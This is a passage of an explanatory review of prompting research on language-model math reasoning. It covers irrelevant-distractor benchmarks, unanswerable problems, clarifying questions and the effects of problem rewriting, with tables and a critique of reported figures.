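| code-davinci-002 | Least-to-Most | 94 | 77.5 | 18 |
| code-davinci-002 | Chain-of-thought, voting | 96 | 88.1 | 30 |
| code-davinci-002 | Least-to-Most, voting | 99 | 93.4 | 45 |
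| text-davinci-003 | Chain-of-thought | 80 | 68.4 | 9 |
| text-davinci-003 | Least-to-Most | 81 | 76.3 | 5 |

Adding one irrelevant sentence to a problem lowered chain-of-thought's score by more than 22 points on code-davinci-002. Without voting, no method consistently solved as many as 30% of the base problems, even with the extra help described below. Voting helped a lot, but the best macro score was only 45%.

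Least-to-Most was generally the most robust method, contrary to the argument against splitting. The exception was its macro score on text-davinci-003, which was reported as 5% and was lower than chain-of-thought's. That figure may be too high, since the paper's separate scores for short and long problems imply 3%. Distractors that mentioned a character caused the most trouble there, and the model solved none of the longer problems consistently with them.

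### How sub-questions can filter facts

Shi and colleagues suggest that writing sub-questions leads a model to the relevant parts of a problem. In the jam problem, the answer to "How many jars did Mara have left?" is a number of jars, so the sister's age has no obvious place in it. Chain-of-thought has no such step, so the model has to either use or ignore each number as it comes up.

The breakdown by type of distractor fits this explanation. On code-davinci-002, chain-of-thought scored 76.6% when the distractor named a stranger and 68.3% when it mentioned one of the problem's characters. Least-to-Most scored 78.2% and 77.0%, and the size of the numbers also made almost no difference to its accuracy. The distractor's topic mattered more, with Least-to-Most scoring 83.4% when it was off-topic and 70.8% when it was on-topic. If sub-questions lead the model to select facts by topic, it can still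 select an irrelevant fact on the right topic.

An irrelevant fact can also end up in the sub-questions. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The irrelevant fact is that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. With Least-to-Most, the model's first sub-question was how much Maria spends on soap every 10 months. It calculated $80, multiplied that by 12 and answered $960 instead of $48. Chain-of-thought also failed, but its answer of $96 was much closer.

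The filter may also help explain Least-to-Most's lead on DROP's football passages, which are full of scores irrelevant to any given question. One worked solution splits a question into sub-questions about the shortest touchdown run and the longest touchdown pass, then lists only the plays of each kind. But it counts a fumble returned for 9 yards as a run, so a good sub-question doesn't guarantee that the model sorts the facts correctly.

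These results are evidence against the claim that splitting in general makes a model easier to mislead. They don't settle the question for Plan-and-Solve or Self-ask, because neither Shi and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues tested those methods on GSM-IC.

### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant facts

Shi and colleagues also tried a much simpler remedy, adding the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" before the examples. On code-davinci-002, this raised chain-of-thought's micro accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8% and Least-to-Most's from 77.5% to 80.6%. Chain-of-thought with the sentence did about as well as Least-to-Most without it, although its macro score was still slightly lower. On ordinary GSM8K problems, the sentence changed neither method's accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

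Putting a distractor in the worked example had a similar effect. When the example about Elsa's and Anna's apples also mentioned Liz's 4 peaches, which the solution ignored, chain-of-thought accuracy rose to 76.8%. Examples with longer solutions were less useful. Going from one example to four raised chain-of-thought accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3%, but lowered it from 70.8% to 69.4% on GSM-IC problems of more than two steps. With the instruction to ignore irrelevant facts, the drop was larger, from 76.0% to 70.6%.

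In 2024, Liao and colleagues reran the test with gpt-3.5-turbo on 1,000 of the variants, with and without Problem Elaboration Prompting. The table gives micro accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | Plain | With elaboration | With the "ignore" sentence | With both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 76.7 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| Chain-of-thought, one example | 82.7 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
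| Least-to-Most, one example | 82.7 | 83.6 | 85.8 | 86.5 |

Elaboration added 6.3 points to zero-shot chain-of-thought, but the single sentence added 6.5 without making the model write anything extra. The sentence also improved consistency more, raising the macro score from 35% to 57%, while elaboration raised it to 46%. The best result in the table came from using one example and the sentence, without elaboration.

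Some of the 6.3-point gain is unrelated to distractors. Liao and colleagues also divide each score by the method's accuracy on the base problems, to isolate how much distractors reduce accuracy. This ratio rose from 89.1% to 92.3%, about half as much as the raw score, which implies that elaboration also helped with the base problems. Explaining the segments alone scored 82.2%, and dividing the text into segments alone scored 79.0%.

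Least-to-Most no longer led chain-of-thought by this point, since the two tied when each had one example. Elaboration added less to Least-to-Most (0.9 points) than to chain-of-thought (2.1 points), so this test doesn't support the argument against splitting. Both gains are small, at 9 and 21 problems in a thousand.

Self-Polish goes further than elaboration and deletes the distractor. Xi and colleagues report that it made several models more robust on GSM-IC, whichever solving method they combined it with. In their example, Grover buys 3 boxes of 20 face masks for $15 and plans to sell the masks at $0.50 each, while his neighbour "made a salary of $10 last year". Asked for Grover's profit, text-davinci-003 first multiplied 3 boxes by $0.50, subtracted the neighbour's $10 and answered −$8.50. After the rewrite removed the neighbour and changed nothing else, the model correctly answered $15.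 It now also accounted for the 20 masks in each box and what they cost, so the distractor had caused more errors than the subtraction of $10.

### Distractors and newer models

Newer models do much better on GSM-IC. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and found that accuracy on GSM-IC stayed high even when the models reasoned for longer.

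They then made the question easier and the distractors worse. A typical prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. It often reached the simple answer and then went back to the distractors. O3's accuracy was more stable.

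On problems with five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shorter answers to 30% on its longer ones when Gema and colleagues didn't control how long it reasoned. The drop didn't appear when they set the amount of reasoning themselves. So the longer reasoning may have been a result of R1's difficulty with the problems rather than its cause.

Two tests on school problems in Bangla found larger losses. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when each problem had two distractors. *DAGGER* (2026) found that the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B lost 14 to 20 points, even though it wrote about five times as much as ordinary models. Distractors about a related person or object were the hardest, as on-topic distractors had been in 2023. The language may explain part of the difficulty, since the models have probably seen much less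 Bangla than English.

The kind of distractor matters in English too. Qu and Gomes cite Mirzadeh and colleagues, who found that a single irrelevant clause could lower accuracy by up to 65%. Because those problems weren't public, Qu and Gomes wrote their own to study how Llama 3.3 70B fails on such problems. They corrected about half of the failures by strengthening a few attention heads, the components that carry information between words. This worked without changing the problem or retraining the model, so the model must often have had what it needed to find the right plan.

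These models are all older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may well lose less accuracy. Evidence up to 2025 suggests that GSM-IC had become too easy to be informative, but that stranger distractors, or ones closer to the problem, still caused errors.

### Problems that have no answer

Mathematics teachers have a classic example of a problem with no answer: "A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain?" In a 1980 study, 78% of first- and second-graders combined the numbers to give an age.

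Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, gave 287 word problems to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, five times each. On standard problems, o3 was right every time. On nonsensical ones, with missing information or an impossible situation, the models declined to answer in only about a third of cases, mostly when the question was plainly unrelated to the facts, as in the problem that asks for the captain's age. O3 solved 29% of the nonsensical problems as if nothing were wrong. In other cases, a model pointed out the fault but calculated an answer anyway, or stated an assumption that made the problem solvable. GPT-5 stated such an assumption 24% of the time.

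Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that the models translate text directly into calculations without forming a picture of the situation, but the wording of the instruction may also explain the results. It told each model that it was solving a mathematical word problem, which implies that a solution exists. Similarly, a pupil who knows that sheep don't determine a captain's age may still answer 36 because the teacher seems to want a number. The researchers themselves expect that models would do better if a prompt told them to check whether a problem is realistic.

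Their review also found that 9 of 100 randomly chosen problems from SVAMP, a benchmark used to test many of the preparatory prompts, were nonsensical. A model that sensibly declines to answer such problems loses marks, so a high SVAMP score partly reflects answering them anyway.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested missing facts more systematically. They say a problem has a missing premise if it had exactly one answer until someone removed a fact. They removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems. In a second set, they paired each SVAMP story with another story's question, so a problem about Paco's cookies ends with a question about how many pencils "she" has. The table shows how often models declined to answer and the average length, in tokens, of their responses to GSM8K problems.

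| Model | Declined, wrong question (%) | Declined, missing number (%) | Length, missing number | Length, complete problem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 46.9 | 202 | 212 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 99.0 | 54.5 | 103 | 156 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 99.0 | 55.7 | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 93.0 | 23.7 | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.3 | 16.5 | 3,246 | 1,226 |

All five models usually noticed when a question was about the wrong subject, but a missing number was much harder for them to notice. Most of the reasoning models also wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, often rereading the question and guessing what the user had meant. Asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. Fan and colleagues blame the way developers train reasoning models. Not all such training can be to blame, since o1 declined to answer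 more often than any other model they tested on the GSM8K problems.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Models could fail on these problems because they don't detect that information is missing, or because they detect it and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the two failures separately by checking each model's written reasoning for signs of detection. The paper also tested a prompt that told the model to check that it had all the necessary information before solving, and to say so if it didn't. The paper's own method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains a model to write whether the question is answerable and to stop there if it isn't. The table gives results in percent, and its last column shows accuracy on answerable questions.

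| Model | Method | Noticed the gap | Declined to answer | Correct if answerable |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | None | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 |
| | Check-first prompt | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | None | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| | Check-first prompt | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

Without help, both models answered more than half of the questions in which they had noticed a gap. The prompt roughly tripled the share they declined. The DeepSeek model noticed gaps only 11 points more often with the prompt, so most of its increase came from declining more often when it noticed one. Training added a great deal for that model but less than 7 points for Qwen. The prompt and training each lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 to 5 points. The prompt also included an instruction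 to answer in as few tokens as possible, which may explain the accuracy lost with it.

The check-first prompt is also a preparatory prompt, but it neither splits nor restates the problem. Gu and colleagues say that Self-ask, Least-to-Most and Plan-and-Solve have a "solve-only" bias because none of them includes this check. The same is true of the restating methods. Self-Polish, for example, tells the model to make a problem easier to answer, which is a poor instruction when the problem has no answer.

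Allowing a model to decline a problem may be enough to change its behaviour. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, gave models 1,102 mathematics problems made unsolvable by removing or contradicting a fact. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, the two Qwen3 models declined most often, but only about a quarter of the time. A prompt that allowed "unsolvable" as an answer raised the rate sharply for every model, although some also began to reject solvable problems.

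They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a problem was solvable. On unsolvable problems in English, the written verdict of Google's Gemma 4 31B agreed with the classifier 27% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 76% with the permissive one. This suggests that much of the relevant information was already present in the model's internal activity and that the ordinary prompt did little to make the model use it. It doesn't prove that the model "believed" a problem was unsolvable, because the classifier learned from the correct labels.

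### Asking the user

If the jam problem leaves out the price, declining to answer is honest, but someone has to supply the price before Mara's takings can be calculated. Self-ask might well produce the right question, how much each jar cost, but it sends that question to the model itself or to a search engine, and neither has that information.

In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) classified between 16% and more than 50% of the questions in several standard question-answering sets as underspecified. The question in their title is an example, because it doesn't say which championship. Models answered better after a rewrite filled in the missing details. The improvement is an upper bound, as the researchers say, because an ordinary restating prompt has no access to what the questioner meant.

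Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, let models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash request missing facts one at a time. They describe each problem by k, the smallest number of missing facts that would settle the answer in every case. Removing the price from the jam problem gives k = 1, and removing the number of broken jars as well gives k = 2. Simple grade-school problems of this kind were nearly too easy to be a useful test. This contrasts sharply with the models that answered such problems without comment, but here the models were told that they could ask.

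Logic puzzles were harder. The models almost never mistook an incomplete puzzle for a complete one, but they underestimated how much was missing. At k = 2, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high, and no model picked exactly the right facts to request in more than 40% of cases. Many stopped asking too early. The models solved the puzzles when the researchers supplied all the missing facts, so they struggled with finding out what they needed, not with solving the puzzles.

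Models that carry out longer tasks for a user also differ in how readily they ask questions. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from such tasks and had a second model judge the questions that agents asked a simulated user. Among attempts in which the agent asked anything, the judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's. The Gemini models most often asked too little, in 31% of theirs. Asking too little was also more common when the task failed, though hard tasks might cause both.

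*AM-Bench* (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, on 48 tasks, in versions with ambiguous or missing information. How often an agent asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models, so the model may not be the main influence on whether an agent asks.

Another option is to decide when to ask without relying on the model's written reasoning. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) used a classifier on the internal activity of four mid-sized models to decide when they should ask a clarifying question. The models completed nearly as many tasks this way as when the researchers told the system which requests were incomplete. Better detection could therefore have helped only a little, and most of the remaining failures must have come from what the models asked or how they used the reply.

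## A controlled test of rewriting by type of problem

When a preparatory prompt helps, it's often unclear whether the new statement of the problem or the extra writing made the difference. *Same Task, Different Statement*, a November 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, separates these effects. One call rewrites the problem, and another solves it with a fixed zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt. The researchers compare the solver's score on the rewritten problem with its score on the original under the same prompt. Two earlier methods, Rephrase and Respond and Least-to-Most, also change the problem, but both tie that change to a particular way of solving it.

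The way a problem is stated can by itself make the problem harder. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, gave five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters prompts that contained several word problems and asked about one of them. Average accuracy was 89.5% with the sentences in order, 76.3% when the sentences within each problem were out of order, and 55.1% when the sentences of all the problems were mixed together. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) found that reasoning models' scores on hard optimisation problems also varied a lot with the presentation. But it's easier to spoil a clear statement than to improve an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues tested whether rewriting can improve ordinary statements.

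### What a rewrite may change

The study treats a problem as a statement x and a goal g, which correspond roughly to context and question. A rewrite turns them into a new pair,

Φ(x, g) = (x′, g′).

The rewriting model doesn't see the correct answer, which the researchers use only for marking. They call a rewrite legal if it meets four conditions:

- It keeps the entities, quantities, units, relations and assumptions that a solver needs.
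- It asks for the same thing and neither adds nor drops a constraint.
- It keeps the same set of correct answers, in the same format and to the same precision.
- It contains neither the answer nor an intermediate result that would require solving the problem.

These rules presuppose that the problem has a correct answer, so the study has nothing to say about missing facts.

### Three families of rewrite

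Decomposition adds intermediate goals to the problem statement without solving them. Typed reformulation presents the task as a different kind of reasoning, such as verification or planning. Concept reduction removes incidental detail at three levels. Level 1 cuts unnecessary narrative, level 2 lists the key quantities and relations, and level 3 makes the statement more symbolic.

For the jam problem, the rewrites might look like this:

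> Decomposition: the original text, followed by "Find how many jars Mara had when she reached the market, then how many of those she sold, then how much money they brought in."
>
> Typed reformulation, as verification: "Mara made 40 jars, 8 broke on the way to the market, and she sold three quarters of the rest at 4 euros each. Which total in euros is consistent with all of these facts?"
>
> Concept reduction, level 1: "Mara made 40 jars. 8 broke on the way to the market. She sold three quarters of the rest at 4 euros each. How much money did she take?"
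>
> Concept reduction, level 2: "Jars made: 40. Jars broken before the sale: 8. Share of the remaining jars sold: three quarters. Price per jar: 4 euros. Find the money taken."
>
> Concept reduction, level 3: "m = 40, b = 8, s = 3/4, p = 4. Find s × (m − b) × p."

The level 3 version gives no intermediate result, so it may well be legal, but it has already turned the story into a calculation and leaves only arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues used that same step to test whether a model understands a word problem. If a solver does better on such a rewrite, the rewriting model may have already done the part that requires understanding.

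The paper doesn't name the model that wrote the rewrites. If that model was stronger than some of the solvers, part of those solvers' gain may be due to its help, as with Claude's plans for St Sauver's diffusion model.

The paper's examples come from logic and programming. In the logic example, GPT-4o-mini answered that an argument was valid after ruling out one possibility and assuming the other. After concept reduction put the premises into symbols, the model identified a gap in them and correctly answered "invalid".

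One coding task was to add a tuple (a fixed sequence of values) to a list. GPT-4o-mini changed the existing list and failed the test. When typed reformulation turned the command into a question about what the list should look like afterwards, the model returned a new list and passed. The original command seems to allow either approach, so the rewrite may have helped because it happened to favor the one the test required.

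### Sub-goals in the statement and sub-questions in Least-to-Most

Decomposition here restates the problem as smaller questions. Zhou and colleagues' full Least-to-Most method differs in that the model answers those questions in separate calls and carries each answer forward.

When the decomposition is part of the problem statement, the solver receives the problem and all the unanswered sub-goals together and writes one solution. It does not have to answer the sub-goals in order, or at all. This is closer to Plan-and-Solve with a plan written in a separate model call, except that the sub-goals specify what to find but not how.

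This way, the solver always has the full text, and a poor sub-goal does less damage if the solver can ignore it. But the solver loses the small steps that separate calls allow. The study's decomposition results are therefore evidence about pointing out a problem's intermediate goals, not about solving them one at a time.

### The problems, the models and the audit

The problems come from eight benchmarks in mathematics, logic and programming, including GSM8K. GPT-4o labelled 7,170 problems three times each by what they mainly require, such as searching, classifying or calculating. The researchers dropped or merged types that were too small or that GPT-4o labelled inconsistently, which left nine types and 6,592 problems. They drew 1,064 for analysis and another 1,064 as a held-out set. People checked the labels of the analysis set and corrected 39.

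Calculation problems made up 60% of the pool but only 16% of the analysis set, because the researchers took more of the rare types so they could compare types. This sampling affects every average. Calculation problems gained relatively little from rewriting, so an ordinary set of maths problems would probably gain less than the averages suggest.

An automatic check screened each rewrite for missing numbers and inserted answers, and GPT-4o then reviewed it. Two human annotators also independently judged a sample of 240 rewrites that had passed, deciding whether each was legal.

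| Family | Rewrites judged | Agreement (%) | Cohen's κ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decomposition | 80 | 100.0 | 1.00 |
| Typed reformulation | 80 | 93.8 | 0.82 |
| Concept reduction | 80 | 91.2 | 0.34 |

Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect and 0 as no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low value for concept reduction to the rarity of illegal rewrites, which makes chance agreement very likely. That is correct, but the two figures together also imply that both annotators rejected about two of the 80 concept reductions and disagreed on seven more. At least one annotator therefore objected to about one in nine, even though these rewrites had passed the audit. Concept reduction was also the family that went on to produce the highest average.

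The solvers were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, two Qwen3 models, two Llama 3.1 models and two versions of DeepSeek-V4. None is among the strongest models of late 2026. DeepSeek (2026) released the V4 models in April with a thinking and a non-thinking mode. The study doesn't specify which mode it used, so it's unclear whether the V4 models worked as reasoning models.

The paper gives the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, as 0 for every model. That can't be quite right if GPT-5-mini accepts only the default of 1, as users report in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Even at 0, a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the hardware, which can change one word and then everything after it. Each model solved each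 version only once, so some of the differences in results between versions are just run-to-run variation.

### Choosing the best version after marking

The study's largest figure comes from oracle selection, which counts a problem as solved if the original statement or any of its rewrites led to the right answer. The eight models averaged 83.6% by this measure, compared with 56.0% on the original statements alone. The 27.6-point difference is an oracle gain because finding the best version requires the answer key. A usable gain is the improvement that remains when someone has to choose a version before knowing which one will work.

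Oracle selection counts a question as solved if any version of it succeeds, so luck can raise the score. If a model had an even chance of solving each of six versions, independently, it would average 50%, but at least one version would succeed 98% of the time. Varied answers can also raise the score. If a question has only two possible answers, such as "valid" and "invalid", it counts as solved once the versions produce both.

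An older experiment shows how large this effect can be with ordinary rewording. In *Paraphrase and Solve* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased GSM8K problems and then solved each version 40 times. Of the paraphrases, 11.7% raised the share of correct solutions by more than 25 points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25 points. Because large losses were about as common as large gains, reporting only the best paraphrases would greatly overstate the benefit of paraphrasing.

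Zhang and colleagues therefore ran controls on GPT-4o-mini to see how much of the oracle gain comes from extra attempts.

| What counts as solved | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|
| The original, one try | 43.7 |
| The original, any of three tries | 50.3 |
| The original, any of six tries | 54.8 |
| The original or any of five free paraphrases | 60.3 |
| The original or any stored structured rewrite | 76.0 |

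Free paraphrases account for about half of the gain from 43.7% to 76.0%, and six tries at the unchanged original account for about a third. The structured rewrites score almost 16 points higher than the paraphrases, which is good evidence that, at least on this model, they do something other than give it another chance. This doesn't establish that they make problems clearer on average, because rewrites that change the problem more also produce more varied answers, and oracle selection counts only the successes.

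GPT-4o-mini is also an odd choice for the only control. It scored 43.7% on the originals in the analysis set but 58.5% on those in the held-out set, a difference of nearly 15 points, while no other model differed by more than 7.2. Even with six tries, it scored lower on the analysis set than it did with one try on the held-out set. Something about the original statements, or how the researchers extracted the answers, may have caused this model unusual trouble, in which case almost any rewrite could have helped it.

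### Three chances against one

The family averages are also scores after selection, but the families didn't have the same number of chances.

| Statement | Versions to choose from | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Original | 1 | 56.0 |
| Decomposition | 1 | 60.5 |
| Typed reformulation | 1 or more | 63.4 |
| Concept reduction | 3 | 68.6 |

Concept reduction scores highest, but a problem counts as solved if any of the three reduction levels worked. On GPT-4o-mini, the best of three concept reductions scored 55.1%, while a control with three tries at the unchanged problem scored 50.3%. More than half of concept reduction's 11.4-point gain on this model could therefore have come from having three tries. The paper gives no score for a single level chosen in advance, which would be the fair comparison with decomposition.

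Decomposition has one rewrite per problem, so its 60.5% involves no hindsight. Always adding the sub-goals raised average accuracy by 4.5 points. Just over half of that gain came from GPT-4o-mini, which improved by 19.3 points. The other seven models gained an average of 2.4 points, though one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lost 2.7.

The small average gain from decomposition combines many changes in both directions. Of all problems, 12.2% were solved only after decomposition and 7.7% only in their original form. Some of these changes would also have occurred between two runs on the same text. But if a problem counts as solved when either version worked, the average is 68.2%, which shows why it would be useful to know in advance which problems to rewrite.

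### Which rewrite suits which problem

The researchers then pooled the results from all eight models and broke them down by problem type. The table gives the largest effects they report, relative to the original statements.

| Type of problem | Family | Change (points) |
|---|---|---:|
| Search (find or filter items) | Decomposition | +8.7 |
| | Typed reformulation | −24.6 |
| Classification (choose among options) | Decomposition | +16.7 |
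| | Typed reformulation | −23.6 |
| Explanation (account for a fact) | Concept reduction | +33.7 |
| Causality (judge a cause) | Concept reduction | +23.2 |
| Planning (schedule under constraints) | Typed reformulation | +33.6 |
| Calculation | Concept reduction | +6.8 |
| | Typed reformulation | +6.0 |

Typed reformulation also worked best for optimisation, design and verification problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each family of prompts supplies what a type of problem lacks. For instance, search and classification problems have intermediate steps that aren't stated, while in problems about explanations and causes, the story obscures the structure.

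The gains for explanation and causality come from the best of three versions, so an ordinary user would see smaller ones. Decomposition's lead on search and classification is more convincing, because its single rewrite scored higher than the best of three concept reductions. The losses from typed reformulation are also convincing, because that family's score fell by about 24 points even though choosing the best version can only raise a score.

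Reframing a question can cause a model to fail. In one case, typed reformulation turned a question about how a typical person would judge the cause of a workplace event into something like a policy evaluation, with extra detail about the scenario. GPT-4o-mini had answered the original correctly, but after the rewrite it missed the cue about what would have happened otherwise. The added detail also makes it doubtful that this rewrite was legal.

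The problem types may partly reflect particular benchmarks. With only eight sources, most of the causality questions could come from one of them and share its format and style. A family that suits that format would then appear to suit causality in general. The held-out problems come from the same eight sources, so testing on them can't rule this out, and the researchers limit their claim to this mixture.

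### Choosing before the answer is known

The held-out test measures usable gains. GPT-4o saw each problem, its domain, and a table showing which family of rewrites had worked best for each type of problem in the analysis set. It could choose a rewrite or keep the original, and was told to favour the original when it was unsure or the statement was already short and clear. A filter then checked each rewrite and restored the original if the rewrite failed.

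For comparison, GPT-4o also chose problems and rewrites without the table. In a third condition, both were chosen at random, with about the same number of rewrites and the same mix of families as under the learned rule. In each condition, between 18% and 20% of the problems were rewritten.

The table gives accuracy in percent on all 1,064 held-out problems. The figures in brackets show the change, in percentage points, on the problems rewritten in each condition.

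| Solver | Original | Untaught choice | Random choice | Learned rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean of eight models | 61.7 | 60.0 (−5.6) | 61.4 (+0.8) | 63.8 (+11.0) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.5 | 58.6 (−2.4) | 61.2 (+10.9) | 60.2 (+9.5) |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.8 | 65.8 (−15.4) | 67.7 (+0.5) | 68.9 (+2.0) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.7 | 65.9 (−1.9) | 62.5 (−0.5) | 68.0 (+6.5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6 | 34.9 (−1.0) | 42.2 (−2.6) | 47.5 (+31.2) |

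The learned rule raised scores by 11.0 points on the problems it rewrote and by 2.0 points overall. A user would notice the overall gain, which is about a fourteenth of the 27.6-point oracle gain on the analysis set. Scores rose by 3.0 points on logic problems and 0.5 on mathematics, and hardly changed on programming.

The 11.0-point gain is an average over very different models. Llama-3.1-8B gained 31.2 points on the rewritten problems, and without it the average is 8.1. GPT-5-mini gained 2.0 points on those problems and almost nothing overall. We'd expect this pattern if a stronger model wrote the rewrites, because the weakest solver would benefit most from its help.

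The untaught choice is a poor baseline for judging the table of preferences. The learned rule had both the filter and the preference for the original, and the random choice had the filter, but the paper describes neither for the untaught choice. Much of the gap between −5.6 and +11.0 could therefore come from avoiding bad rewrites. Among problems that a model had originally solved, the untaught choice turned 13.0% into failures and the learned rule 1.3%.

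Random choice is the better comparison, and the learned rule beat it by about 10 points on the problems rewritten under each method. But for GPT-4o-mini, random choice did slightly better than the learned rule, overall and on the rewritten problems. This fits the suspicion that almost any rewrite helped this model. It is also another reason not to rely on controls that used only GPT-4o-mini.

#### Figures that don't fit together

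Some of these results are inconsistent. If a condition rewrites a fifth of the problems and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall change should be about a fifth of the change on the rewritten ones. The results for the learned rule fit this calculation. Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 31.2 points on 18.7% of the problems should add 5.8 points overall, and the table shows 5.9.

The same model's reported losses under the untaught choice are very inconsistent. It lost 1.0 point on the 208 problems whose statements changed, which is about two problems, or 0.2 points overall, but its reported overall loss is 6.7 points. To account for the difference, about 69 more problems would have to have gone from right to wrong even though their statements hadn't changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a similar discrepancy under the random choice, losing 0.5 points on problems whose statements changed and 4.2 points overall.

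Fresh runs on the unchanged problems could explain discrepancies of about a point, which several of the other models have. They probably don't explain a discrepancy of 69 problems, so a mistake in the table seems more likely. If Llama's overall score is wrong, the untaught choice lowered scores by about 0.9 points on average across the eight models instead of 1.7. If the score on the rewritten problems is wrong, the true loss on those problems was about 34 points, and the eight-model average should be nearer −10 than −5.6. The learned rule does better in either case, and its own figures are consistent.

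### Usable gains in other studies

Han, Seo and colleagues (2025) also compared choosing types of rewrite in hindsight with choosing them in advance. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Problem Paraphrasing*, they had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite competition problems in twelve ways, from renaming the variables to using a metaphor. The solver then received the original problem with five of the rewrites. A small classifier, trained on other problems, predicted which types would help.

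| Problem text given to the solver | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original only | 35.4 | 67.1 |
| With the same five types for every problem | 43.8 | 66.4 |
| With five types chosen by the classifier | 43.1 | 68.7 |
| With the best five for each problem, in hindsight | 45.1 | 67.1 |

Most of the small model's hindsight gain was usable in this test, but choosing types for each problem didn't help. Using the same five types for every problem worked slightly better than using the classifier's choices, though the researchers had picked those five by their scores on the same test problems, which gives the fixed set some advantage. GPT-4o had little to gain from any method.

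One type of rewriting breaks the problem into steps within its statement, and is the type most similar to Zhang and colleagues' decomposition. Used alone with Llama 3.1 8B, it raised accuracy in five of seven areas of mathematics, including from 14.0% to 23.7% in counting and probability. But GPT-4.1-mini wrote the breakdowns, so they may contain helpful information that Llama couldn't have generated. In algebra, a metaphorical version of the problem lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 19.9%.

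Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, avoid that problem by having the same model rewrite and solve. The model answers the original twice and stops if the answers agree. If they differ, it tries two more times. If those answers also differ, it simplifies the problem and solves the new version once. This procedure requires no answer key. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B in percent.

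| Method | MATH-500 | Gaokao | OlympiadBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority vote over six answers | 87.6 | 79.7 | 50.7 |
| Any of the same six answers correct (oracle) | 91.6 | 82.6 | 59.5 |
| Rewrite after repeated disagreement | 92.8 | 82.9 | 61.9 |

The method scored higher than an oracle that picked the correct answer whenever it appeared in six attempts at the original problem, so rewriting produced some correct answers that repeated attempts had not. It also mattered which problems received each treatment. When the researchers assigned the same number of problems to each treatment at random, average accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.6%. In a separate check, rewriting problems on which the first two answers agreed lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

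Rewriting may have helped mainly by producing problems that the model could finish within the limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, rather than by improving its understanding. Doubling the limit raised Qwen3-8B's ordinary score on OlympiadBench from 46.4% to 60.7%, so many of its failures were probably unfinished solutions. It also shrank the method's lead over majority voting on that benchmark from 11.2 points to 2.6.

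Some of the rewrites would also have failed Zhang and colleagues' audit. In one problem, 50 people joined a football club, 60 joined a table tennis club and 70 joined at least one of the two, and the question was how likely a football club member was to also play table tennis. The simplified version kept the question but dropped all three numbers. The model had correctly answered 0.8 before the rewrite, but afterward it made up membership figures and answered one third. On the OlympiadBench problems with repeated disagreement, the share of such harmful rewrites fell from 2.8% to 1.4% with an instruction to keep every detail, and the rewrites fixed nearly as many wrong answers (29.4% instead of 31.0%).

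## What the preparatory step adds for current models, and what it costs

Reasoning models already do some splitting and restating in their chain of thought without being asked. A preparatory prompt could still raise their accuracy, reduce the tokens they need to reach an answer, or leave a record that a person can check for misreadings. A prompt that does one of these may not do the others.

### What models write without being asked

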